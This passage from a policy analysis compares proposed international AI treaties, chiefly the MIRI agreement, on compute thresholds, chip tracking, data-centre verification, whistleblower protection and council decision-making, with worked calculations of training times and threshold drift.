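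Scholefield and colleagues would have the safety institutes set and revise the compute threshold in the conditional treaty and decide how to count compute, perhaps with other measures added. Crossing the threshold would trigger audits rather than a ban. The institutes would test the model, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Barten's original article in TIME proposes a numerical limit on risk rather than compute. Laboratories could go on developing general AI if they showed a regulator that the chance of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year. Barten describes this as the level that people accept for nuclear reactors, although the American goal that Scholefield and colleagues cite, for damage to a reactor core, is five times looser at 0.01 per cent. Engineers can calculate such a figure for a reactor from the failure rates of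 pumps and valves. Nobody has a comparable method for AI, so the figure is an aspiration for now.

*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a later version of the argument in the South China Morning Post, proposes that governments use their control over computing power to make developers cooperate with the institutes.

### Why the ceilings differ a thousandfold

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because they think one set too high could be catastrophic. Their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art when they wrote. They wanted some margin in case algorithms improved. They point out that states have accepted limits below what they already had, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the United States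 and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

Aguirre and ControlAI can set a higher ceiling than the MIRI agreement because they place more restrictions on systems below it. Aguirre grades AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Before training a system that is strong in all three, a developer would need official approval of a safety and security plan. Before releasing it, the developer would need approval of a safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays within authorised bounds. Those duties apply however little compute the system used. Training above the 10²⁷ ceiling would be prohibited, whatever the safety case, until countries agreed to lift the cap. ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, also has a rule that applies at any scale, which forbids using AIs to improve other AIs. Both plans are still more permissive than the MIRI agreement,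 but by less than the thousandfold difference in ceilings suggests.

The gap also looks smaller when measured in time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a factor of a thousand is a little over six years of progress. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could then match in the early 2030s what took 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. The compute-cap treaty and the MIRI agreement both prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but they came two years apart. At the same rate of progress, 10²⁴ FLOP at the later date could achieve what took about nine times as much compute at the earlier one, so the later limit is effectively looser.

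The MIRI agreement's lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, is also looser than the compute-cap treaty's 10²¹. A single H100 can reach 10²¹ FLOP in twelve days, so the compute-cap treaty would have regulated many university projects. Hobbyists are unlikely to cross MIRI's threshold by accident, and Scher and colleagues regard models trained with that much compute as harmless so far.

### What a limit on speed adds

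A small cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

Scher and colleagues chose their thresholds so that someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, twice its 16-bit speed, so sixteen of them at 50 per cent use perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long.

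They give the times for larger clusters as well. The last column below extends their calculation to the higher ceiling.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days |

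A large data centre could exceed MIRI's limit in a few hours, so inspectors would have to know what its hardware is doing at all times. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to enforce, because only a handful of very large facilities could reach it within a year, but it would allow far more capable models.

Limiting a cluster's computing speed sets a minimum time for a training run of a given size. At ControlAI's maximum of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about the full 16-bit speed of 10,000 H100s, a developer would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give other states that long to notice. The limit helps only if developers cannot secretly link clusters, so someone still has to monitor the connections between them.

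Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to the rate at which a finished AI computes while it runs. A cap on training doesn't restrict this rate, since a lawfully trained model could still run on as many chips as its owner could afford. The essay Keep the Future Human describes chips controlled by a "governor", an outside authority that licenses their use and could hold a model below a chosen speed. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights could produce up to 500 million tokens a second before reaching the limit. Only an enormous deployment, or a system that spent a huge amount of computation on each answer, would reach it.

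### One training run under Article IV

Suppose several Brazilian universities want to train a translation model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of text, and Brazil has joined the MIRI agreement. Under the rule of six operations per weight per token, the training would use 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. This is between the two thresholds, so the project is legal but needs permission.

Brazil, as the Party, must report the run to the agreement's technical body before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, at the data centre or over a secure system, with a log of what they open and safeguards against copying. If they cannot see enough, the body may refuse the run. The body also approves in advance a set of small changes that the universities may make during training, which they must report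 as they make them.

American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre. They check the code against the whitelist of permitted techniques, and both must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets them no deadline and does not list acceptable grounds for refusal, so one official could hold up a Brazilian translation project over an unrelated dispute.

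Once training starts, the technical body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights at intermediate stages. If it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause to this run or to a whole class of similar runs until it considers them safe to continue. It can also ask for the finished model and test it, which helps it judge whether the thresholds are still set correctly. The inspectors may not take away any data or storage devices.

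Training would take about a day on 1,000 H100s, much less time than the paperwork, and a pause order would have to arrive within hours to make any difference. The universities could use 100 chips instead. Training would then take ten days, giving the monitors a realistic chance to react. Article IV does not require this, although the technical body could presumably ask for it in an annex.

A Party that discovers an unapproved training run above the thresholds must report and halt it. Training may resume only with the technical body's approval.

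### Exceptions

The technical body still oversees training that exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP under one of the agreement's exceptions. It can presume approval for the same kinds of work between the thresholds, so a hospital's project would face less uncertainty than the Brazilian universities do.

Article IV describes these exceptions by a model's purpose, which is a weak guide to what the model can do. A medical assistant made by training a general language model on a lot of medical text could also write software or plan a fraud. Under the agreement, the head of the technical body judges which models qualify, subject to veto by the states that oversee the body.

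Aguirre's liability rules are based on the characteristics of the AI system. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI would be liable for any harm it did, whether or not they were at fault. They would face only ordinary liability if they showed that the system was weak, narrow or passive, that its risk was negligible, or that it used at most a tenth of the compute allowed under the caps. The definitions would need refining, but labelling a system as medical would not be enough to qualify for ordinary liability.

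### Models that already exist

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training, and developers had publicly released the weights of many of them. Citing the research group Epoch AI, Scher and colleagues give figures for two of these open-weight models: about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

Training compute at the frontier had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If the leading open-weight models kept pace, the best of them in late 2026 used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the ceilings in the MIRI agreement, the compute-cap treaty and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Compute for the largest closed models is harder to estimate because their developers seldom publish the figures. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same growth rate, the frontier would have passed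 10²⁷ by early 2026, though actual growth may well have been slower. No known model had reached 10²⁷ when ControlAI and Aguirre chose that figure, but even with slower growth it can no longer be far above the frontier.

The compute-cap treaty would require states to prohibit the development, possession and use of any system above its ceiling. Taken literally, this would make it illegal to keep an old copy of DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using released models, so they try only to stop people from making large improvements to them. The MIRI agreement therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and prohibits post-training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

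The cap is about 3 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, enough to adapt a model to a new task but probably not to transform it. DeepSeek made R1, which reasons at length before it answers, by training V3 further. Published estimates of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 suggest that the further training used several times what the cap would allow, though both figures are rounded and the difference between them is uncertain.

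Article IV caps the compute for each post-training run but has no explicit rule for adding successive runs together. Someone with 16 H100s could train an old model for six days, stop short of 10²² FLOP, and start again. None of these runs would have to be reported, and thirteen of them would take the total past 10²³ FLOP in about eleven weeks. The technical body could reasonably treat them as a single run, but the drafters should say so explicitly.

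Aguirre's method of counting closes the gap by adding the compute used for fine-tuning, and for preparing its data, to that of the original model. It would not combine well with MIRI's thresholds, however, because R1 starts at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and even an hour of harmless fine-tuning would produce a prohibited model. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, whatever compute they take. This is closer to what regulators care about, but somebody has to establish that the capabilities have increased.

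### A fixed cap after five years

Suppose that negotiators set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP and never change it, while algorithms improve threefold a year.

| Years later | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁴ run from the first year | First-year FLOP needed to match a new 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
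| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

By the fifth year, a developer could lawfully train a model that would have required 243 times the compute limit when the agreement began. Soon after the fourth year, a model that originally required the full limit would take less than 10²² FLOP to train, so a developer could train it without telling anyone. A year later, sixteen H100s could train it in three days. To keep the original standard, the technical body would have to lower its prohibition threshold to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the current monitoring threshold. It would also have to find much smaller clusters, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the hardest part of enforcement.

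MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent this slide. Scher guesses that the ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If so, and if progress is proportional to effort, five years would bring an improvement of 6 to 73 per cent instead of a factor of 243. Both assumptions are shaky, but the difference is large enough to show that the thresholds depend on the research ban. A treaty that capped compute without restricting research would have to lower its cap repeatedly.

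How often the thresholds need revising depends on how much growth in capability the parties will tolerate between revisions. The compute-cap treaty provides for a review at least once a year, but a year's progress would triple what a developer can achieve under the cap. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would limit the growth between revisions to about 20 per cent. Diplomats rarely meet that often, so several of the proposals assign the revisions to a technical agency. Even an agency could respond to another leap like the transformer only after it had happened.

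### Compute as a proxy for danger

A total of training compute misses or undercounts several ways of making a model more capable. Post-training is the easiest for a treaty to handle, because it is still training and inspectors can count it. Reasoning at run time is harder to handle. A model that works through a problem in many steps, or tries a hundred solutions and keeps the best, can do much better than the same model answering immediately, but the extra computation is inference, which the MIRI agreement does not count toward the training total.

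Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they date to the first of OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models in 2024. They say the technical body's reviews should look for new prompting methods that make old models perform better, and that the body should adjust the thresholds accordingly. But lowering a training threshold does nothing about a model that people already have. Their main reply is that if states stop training before any model is dangerous, extra reasoning will be applied to weaker models.

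Distillation complicates the counting of training compute. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce examples and trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate them. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under Article II of the MIRI agreement, a student trained with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP is below the monitoring threshold even if training its teacher took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body could control larger students by leaving distillation off the whitelist, since the definition of AI methods includes generating data. That control would not cover students trained with less than 10²² FLOP either.

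Aguirre would count all the computation that contributed to the student, including the teacher's training and the generation of the examples, tracing back to material that a person had significantly changed. By this method, the same student's total would exceed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This measures more accurately where the student's abilities came from, but it would be very hard to apply to data from the open web, which now contains a lot of AI-written text with no record of which model produced it. Aguirre also excludes discarded trial models, whereas MIRI's definition of a training run includes large automated searches for good settings. Under Aguirre's rule, a developer could use a lot of compute on failed trials and count only the successful run.

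In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour make a more general objection to a proposed US ban on new data centres. They argue that it would not directly address the risks from AI and would still allow something dangerous to be built, and they want a prohibition on superintelligence itself. A compute cap alone has the same weakness, but none of the main texts uses one alone. A prohibition on superintelligence also still needs a test that officials can apply before the system exists.

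Scholefield and colleagues review the other candidates for such a test, and none looks better. The number of weights tends to rise with training compute but is harder to monitor. Data quality has no standard measure, and model designs are hard to quantify. PauseAI would include expected capabilities in its threshold, but concedes that they are hard to predict and that the rule might be hard to enforce.

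Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a compute limit works only while capable AI needs a lot of training. In 2025 they judged that their agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but warned that the technical situation could deteriorate if states delayed. Once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run, or that can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would probably require more invasive measures than those in Article IV.

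## Counting chips and checking their use

Inspectors can check a compute limit only if they know where the chips are and what they are being used for. In the MIRI agreement, Article V requires existing chips to be kept where inspectors can see them, Article VI requires new chips to be tracked from the factory, and Article VII requires checks on how chips are used. Article X adds intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections in case a state has lied.

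### Declaring the chips that already exist

Article V applies to "covered chip clusters", which are sets of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they share a site, work together on a job, or are in machines whose connections carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that hobbyists would not exceed by accident, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and exempt, but if a third were added in the same building, the article would cover all three. The limit is on capacity, so fewer chips are needed to exceed it as chips get faster. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s has the capacity of about 18 H100s, so a university department that owned one would have to declare it.

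Each Party has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find every covered cluster on its territory and move it into a facility declared to the technical body. The Party must also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips, even within one country, requires the technical body's approval and at least 14 days' notice from the Party so that inspectors can watch. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors have supervised their destruction and the technical body has coordinated its certification. Owners may not salvage parts without permission.

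Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under inspection. Owners of small clusters might have to move their machines into a bigger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Article V suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The technical body can tell a Party with too many sites to merge some.

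The 120-day deadline is optimistic. An appendix by Scher and colleagues on locating chips has a slower timetable. The table compares that timetable with the time a cluster would need to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, smallest in the band | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, largest in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Under 3 hours at 100,000 |
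| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | 11.7 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | 117 days |

Most AI chips are in relatively few, very large data centres, so monitors would be able to see most of the world's capacity within days. The later dates roughly match how long the smallest cluster in each band would need for a prohibited run, but larger clusters are much faster. A cluster of 900 H100s could finish seven such runs before day 100.

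The appendix also contradicts Article V, since a government that followed the appendix's timetable would be in breach of Article V from day 121. The drafters could fix this by making 120 days the deadline for owners to report their clusters and giving the authorities two years to look for owners who failed to report.

The authorities would look for those owners using sales records, interviews with people who build and maintain data centres, and inspections. They could also offer to buy chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who bring theirs in. Sales records miss many chips, however. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, one of the two countries where an accurate count matters most.

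### Following new chips from the factory

Under Article VI, monitoring starts when a factory makes an AI chip's processor or high-bandwidth memory. It continues through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, and ends only when the chip is in a declared cluster. If monitors cannot track a factory, it must stop making AI chips until they can. The article leaves the monitoring methods to an annex.

Scher and colleagues expect monitoring chip production to be fairly easy because it is concentrated in a few places. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants support, and inspectors can currently recognise the chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. They concede that China has its own emerging supply chain, so foreign monitors would have to work in factories that Beijing considers strategic.

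The closest precedent cited is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile plants for thirteen years and, in some cases, X-ray the vehicles that came out. A missile is easier to recognise from outside than a chip, so chip inspectors would probably need to see more of the factory.

Parties may generally sell chips to one another, but not to outsiders. Each sale of manufacturing equipment needs the consensus of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, whose first members are the United States and China. Equipment is more restricted because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer, and the drafters worry that a state might join, build up an industry and then leave. For the same reason, the Council may cap the number of AI chips made each year, at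 a level that lets owners replace old chips and expand modestly. The article gives no number.

Scher and colleagues considered going further, by destroying existing chips or ending production. A state that wanted to break out would then have to rebuild a chip industry, which they think might take a decade or more. They decided against it because existing AI services are valuable and because they believe monitoring can work. But with the chips still in place, a state could break out very quickly. If a government expelled the inspectors from a centre with 100,000 H100s, everyone would know at once, but the centre could pass the training limit in less than three hours.

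### What a running data centre reveals

Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what they are being used for. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists periodic audits of a data centre's chips separately from continuous oversight of the centre, and Article VII of the MIRI agreement requires continuous oversight. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can confirm that nobody has removed or rewired anything. Instruments outside the chips measure power, heat and network traffic.

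Network traffic can help distinguish training from inference because the two move data differently. In a large training run, each chip works out changes to the weights from its share of the data, and the chips must exchange a great deal of data to combine these changes before they continue. A finished model can run on a small group of chips that exchange little with other groups, and the text going in and out is tiny by comparison. With the algorithms of 2025, slow connections between machines could therefore permit inference while making large training runs impractical. The technical body may limit the speed of these connections, the speed of the chips or the precision of their arithmetic. Slowing connections works only as long as training needs fast ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten list training methods that need less bandwidth among the trends that would make a compute limit harder to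 maintain.

Operators must also declare what work their chips have done, and the technical body can have some of it run again. For a training run, inspectors would start from a saved copy of the weights, repeat the declared steps and see whether they arrive at the next saved copy. They need to repeat only a sample:

chance of finding a false declaration = 1 − (1 − share of declarations that are false)ⁿ

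Inspectors pick declarations at random and rerun the work they describe. If 1 per cent are false, 300 reruns give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false declaration. Reruns test only declared work, so inspectors still need power and network measurements to show that the chips did nothing else.

The last group of methods uses mechanisms built into the chips, which could report a chip's location or activity, or let an outside authority switch it off. Current chips are not secure enough for this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state afraid of being caught, and they think retrofitting existing chips would take another year or two. Until then, checks require people on site. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a cluster, Article VII requires the owner to power it off, and inspectors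 check that it stays off.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, concludes that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing purpose-built verification hardware. This is an engineering forecast, and the practical work is at an early stage. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that a consortium of government and industry coordinate efforts to build a fully verifiable data centre, along with testbeds and prize competitions. The IAEA's mature system for monitoring nuclear sites has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals, but the agency has had decades to install them.

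Data centres also hold military secrets and customers' data. Article VII lets sensitive sites accept more automated checks in exchange for less physical access by foreign inspectors. This may be the only way to get armies and intelligence agencies to agree, but inspectors would then have the least physical access to the sites that other states suspect most.

### Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

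None of these checks covers a data centre that a state has left off its register. Article X relies mainly on spying to find those. Parties use their "national technical means", the arms-control term for satellites, intercepted signals and other remote observation. Each party promises not to interfere with the others' means or deliberately conceal anything from them. Scher and colleagues borrowed this language from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They did not give the technical body its own intelligence service, because that would be unprecedented and states that fear superintelligence will watch each other anyway.

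Whistleblowers are the other main source of information. Article X protects employees, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with their families and close associates. Confidentiality agreements cannot be enforced against them, and Parties offer them asylum, travel documents and help with safe transit. IAEA safeguards have no equivalent protection. American precedents for the asylum include a 1949 law that admits up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The drafters considered adding payments but worried that governments would see them as bribes for citizens to defect.

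Two clauses of Article X conflict. The technical body must protect a whistleblower's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary, but it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. On a literal reading, a Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese project would therefore be reporting it to the Chinese government, and an American would have the same problem with the US government. The same rule would discourage other countries from sharing intelligence about either power. An explicit exception for reports about those two governments would solve most of this.

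Any Party may ask for a challenge inspection if there is credible information about a suspected site. The state concerned must give access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. In the meantime, officials from another Party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each Party can face at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council changes the number. That is enough to follow up good leads but far too few to search a country's data centres one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly the demand of 100 H100s. If one country had 2,000 of them, inspecting each one once would take 100 years at 20 inspections a year.

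The more serious weakness of the MIRI procedure is that the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection on their own soil, though the other side could still learn something from a refusal. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is modelled, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

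### How the other plans compare

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* relies more on licences. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it proposes inspectors, shutdown switches, approval before training and a register of chip locations. It would also require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, which banks call Know Your Customer.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also begin with cloud companies, which would report how much compute each customer uses. States would track chip sales through customs and financial records, look for data centres using overhead imagery and electricity data, and carry out routine or challenge inspections. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might do the inspections to reduce suspicion between states. They rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible check, followed by remote sensing, inspections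 and mechanisms in the hardware. Checking cloud customers costs little and would identify most companies that rent enough chips for a large training run, but it would reveal little about a government that owns its chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 taxonomy classifies the measures found in eight proposals. Four are broader plans, including the MIRI agreement and *A Narrow Path*, and four are studies of verification. The taxonomy does not cover the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Barten co-wrote, but the table adds it for comparison, using the provisions that Scholefield and colleagues recommend.

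| Measure | How many of the eight include it | MIRI agreement | ControlAI's plan | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register of chip locations | 7 | Yes | Yes | Reports of sales and purchases |
| Challenge inspections | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 | Yes | No | Transfers only |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
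| Monitoring of power use | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Rerunning declared work | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moving chips into monitored sites | 1 | Yes | No | No |

The taxonomy starts from the principle that any hardware that could be used to break an agreement must be under some form of control. States must therefore prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals concentrate on chips that are already monitored. For Aguirre's essay and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, they list no measures for finding hidden chips. The classification is a little rough, since it leaves signals intelligence out of the MIRI agreement's measures even though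 Article II names it.

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for dangerous AI falls. Monitored chips can still be watched however low the limit goes, and the supply of new ones is likely to stay concentrated for some years. But a small data centre looks much like any other commercial building. In one study they cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better than open research. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents where a state is actively hiding something.

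The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, though it has located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think others could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

The MIRI agreement limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites become unreliable for finding clusters below roughly 10,000, over six hundred times that limit. Between those sizes, the agreement depends on honest registration, sales records and informants. ControlAI's ceiling on computing speed, equal to about 10,000 H100s, is near the limit of what satellites can find, but its licensing threshold, at about 100 H100s, is well below it.

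Critics have objected that tracking chips leads to a surveillance state. Much of this debate concerns Plan A, a July 2026 proposal to spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Plan A would register and inspect chip factories, their customers and data centres. The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this to American rules on addictive medicines, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies but leave most people alone. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. This is a good answer for counting chips, but it is less convincing if governments also have to know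 what people ask AI systems to do.

### When running a model is the danger

Scher and colleagues argue that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. They also assumed, in August 2025, that running existing AIs would do little to advance superintelligence, so monitors could focus on training and largely ignore what finished models were doing.

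That assumption is hard to defend in late 2026, now that AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. The drafters knew it might not last, and cited independent experts whose median estimates of when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033. But running AI can become a concern before it automates all of that research, because even partial help lets each human researcher get more done.

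AI would probably speed up research less under the agreement than it does at the leading laboratories. Those laboratories have enormous amounts of compute for experiments, whereas researchers under the agreement, human or AI, could not lawfully test their ideas in large training runs. This would slow them down considerably but not stop them, because many algorithmic ideas need only a few chips to develop, and every improvement in efficiency allows more capable models to be trained within the fixed limit.

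Monitors would therefore have to look at what models are working on, at least in the large data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes uses at inference time, and the size and speed of inference computing, among the things that verification might cover. The amount of use is easier to check than its purpose, so inspectors could start by asking the heaviest customers what they were doing. But many of these customers would be ordinary software companies, and code that makes a neural network train faster can look very much like code that speeds up a weather forecast. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity.

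To tell them apart, a person or program would have to read users' instructions, the code that models write and the results of their experiments. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive that monitoring is. Research logs would also contain the discoveries that the agreement is meant to suppress, and American and Chinese inspectors would read them every day.

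Small clusters and copies of models would need attention too. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. The agreement would let anyone run such a model without declaring the hardware. The technical body could lower the limit, but would then have to find even smaller clusters. It could also keep a register of who holds the most capable models, which Articles V to VII do not require. A register might work for models that companies have kept private, but it would be useless for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

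The agreement as written may already demand some of this. Article VIII bans certain research whether a person or an AI does it, and Article VII requires owners to power off chips if the technical body cannot be sure that nobody is using them for prohibited activities. Read strictly, the agreement would require a data centre to shut down if inspectors could not tell whether its models were doing banned research. That would also stop the ordinary AI services that run in the same buildings, and continued access to those services is one of the main benefits the agreement offers its members.

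## Who decides: councils, technical bodies and safety institutes

The MIRI agreement leaves many of its most important decisions until after it enters into force. These include revising the compute thresholds, choosing the training techniques that developers may use, defining which research is controlled and which is banned, and deciding whether a doubtful data centre may keep running. Article III divides this work between an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the regime from day to day.

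### A council of two

The Council sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the Director-General, who heads the technical body for a four-year term that the Council can renew once. The Council acts only by consensus, so when the two governments disagree, the existing rules stay in force. Each government can also veto any decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues wanted a technical body that could act quickly, but they did not expect either government to trust it to make final decisions.

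The Council can recall the Director-General, but the consensus rule presumably requires both members to agree, so one government could keep in office someone the other wanted to dismiss. The other government could retaliate by vetoing everything the Director-General did, which would leave the technical body with very little power.

Parties without a seat on the Council have no vote, but the Council may invite selected governments to its discussions and show them sensitive information. Every Party also sends a representative to the division that classifies research. The Council may admit new members, and Scher and colleagues leave its membership to negotiation because strong states, such as the permanent members of the UN Security Council, will join the agreement only if it suits them. MIRI's own summary describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese.

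There is a practical reason to keep the Council small, which is that each new member brings another veto. Suppose that every member objects to one proposal in ten, independently of the others:

chance that a proposal passes = 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of members

If every council member has a veto and independently approves 90 per cent of proposals, a council of two passes 81 per cent of them, a council of five passes 59 per cent, and a council of fifteen passes 21 per cent. Real governments often object to the same proposals, so the figures for larger councils are too low, but a council of fifteen with vetoes would still be slow.

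### Lowering a threshold

Suppose the agreement has been in force for two years. The technical body tests newly trained models, as Article XIII permits, and finds that 10²³ FLOP now produces a model as capable as 10²⁴ FLOP did at the start, an improvement of about threefold each year. The Director-General wants to lower the prohibition threshold to 10²³ FLOP.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately lower the threshold, change the size of chip cluster that owners must declare, or redraw the boundaries of restricted research. These emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. A large data centre can finish a prohibited run in hours, so a month would be a long time to wait for permission.

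Each Council member's general veto seems to apply during those thirty days as well, so either government could cancel the new limit on the first day. The emergency power therefore helps when the Council is slow, but not when it is divided. Article III does not stop the Director-General from reissuing the order on day 31, although a government that had deliberately let the first one lapse would surely veto the second.

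The procedure for less urgent changes is unclear. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, which suggests that the Council has to approve them, but under Article XIV the technical body may make such changes itself, subject to veto. A government that would rather stall than refuse openly can block a change by not replying if the Council has to approve it, but not if the Council only has a veto. The veto rule would be better for lowering thresholds, and a later draft should adopt it explicitly.

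Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax its limits. Consensus also makes the limits equally hard to tighten. This matters more for a cap on training compute than for a cap on missile launchers, which permits roughly the same force from year to year. If algorithms keep improving, a fixed compute cap permits more capable models each year, so a government that wanted a weaker agreement would only have to block every revision. At the historical rate of algorithmic improvement, a year of deadlock would have the same effect as tripling the limit.

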